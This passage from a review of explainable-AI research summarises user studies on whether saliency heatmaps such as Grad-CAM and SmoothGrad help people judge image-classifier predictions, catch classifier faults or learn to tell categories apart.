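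The heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common they are in practice. On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's confidence then made 84.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 88.8% for those who saw the best heatmap. But the map of the main object, which had no connection with the classifier, also improved accuracy by at least about 2 points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from directing people to the object rather than from explaining the label.

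Heatmaps that matched the object's location more closely were hardly more useful. The correlation between this match and people's accuracy was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for the other combinations of method and dataset. Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right, much as attention did in the VQA experiments.

### When heatmaps help

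Heatmaps usually add little benefit when the AI's advice is correct, even though this is the easiest case. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not significant. Adding heatmaps to Michigan's standard model brought a similar gain of 1.5 points. When the AI has already given a person the correct answer, a heatmap can do little more than make them more likely to accept it.

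Heatmaps are more useful when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look. In the chess study, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, although two other kinds made them play worse. Müller also found consistent benefits when people used maps to learn to tell similar categories apart, such as bird species, and then took a test. In that setting, the map shows learners which part to examine, and they make the decision themselves. Maps rarely helped people estimate age or diagnose disease, where most of the problem remains even after they know where to look.

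Whether people benefit from a visibly wrong map may depend on what they think their task is. Müller reports that when people judged the AI, maps often helped with its wrong predictions and did little for its right ones, but when people judged the image, maps helped only if the AI was right. The Michigan clinicians were diagnosing patients, so they may have looked at the colours for signs of disease rather than signs of a faulty model.

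After each X-ray, Kayser and colleagues asked participants how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right or wrong. That question could have prompted people to examine the maps as evidence about the AI, which may be one reason why poor maps helped them notice some errors in that study. This is a guess, because no experiment described here compared the same maps with and without such a question, though it would be simple to test.

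People who judge the AI directly still miss faults. In studies by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), participants decided how strongly to recommend a classifier for sale. Maps made them less likely to recommend one that relied on an irrelevant feature, such as the background, but did not lead them to reject it completely. The maps helped less when the fault came from wrong labels in the training data or from unfamiliar images. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the classifier by the labels it assigned.
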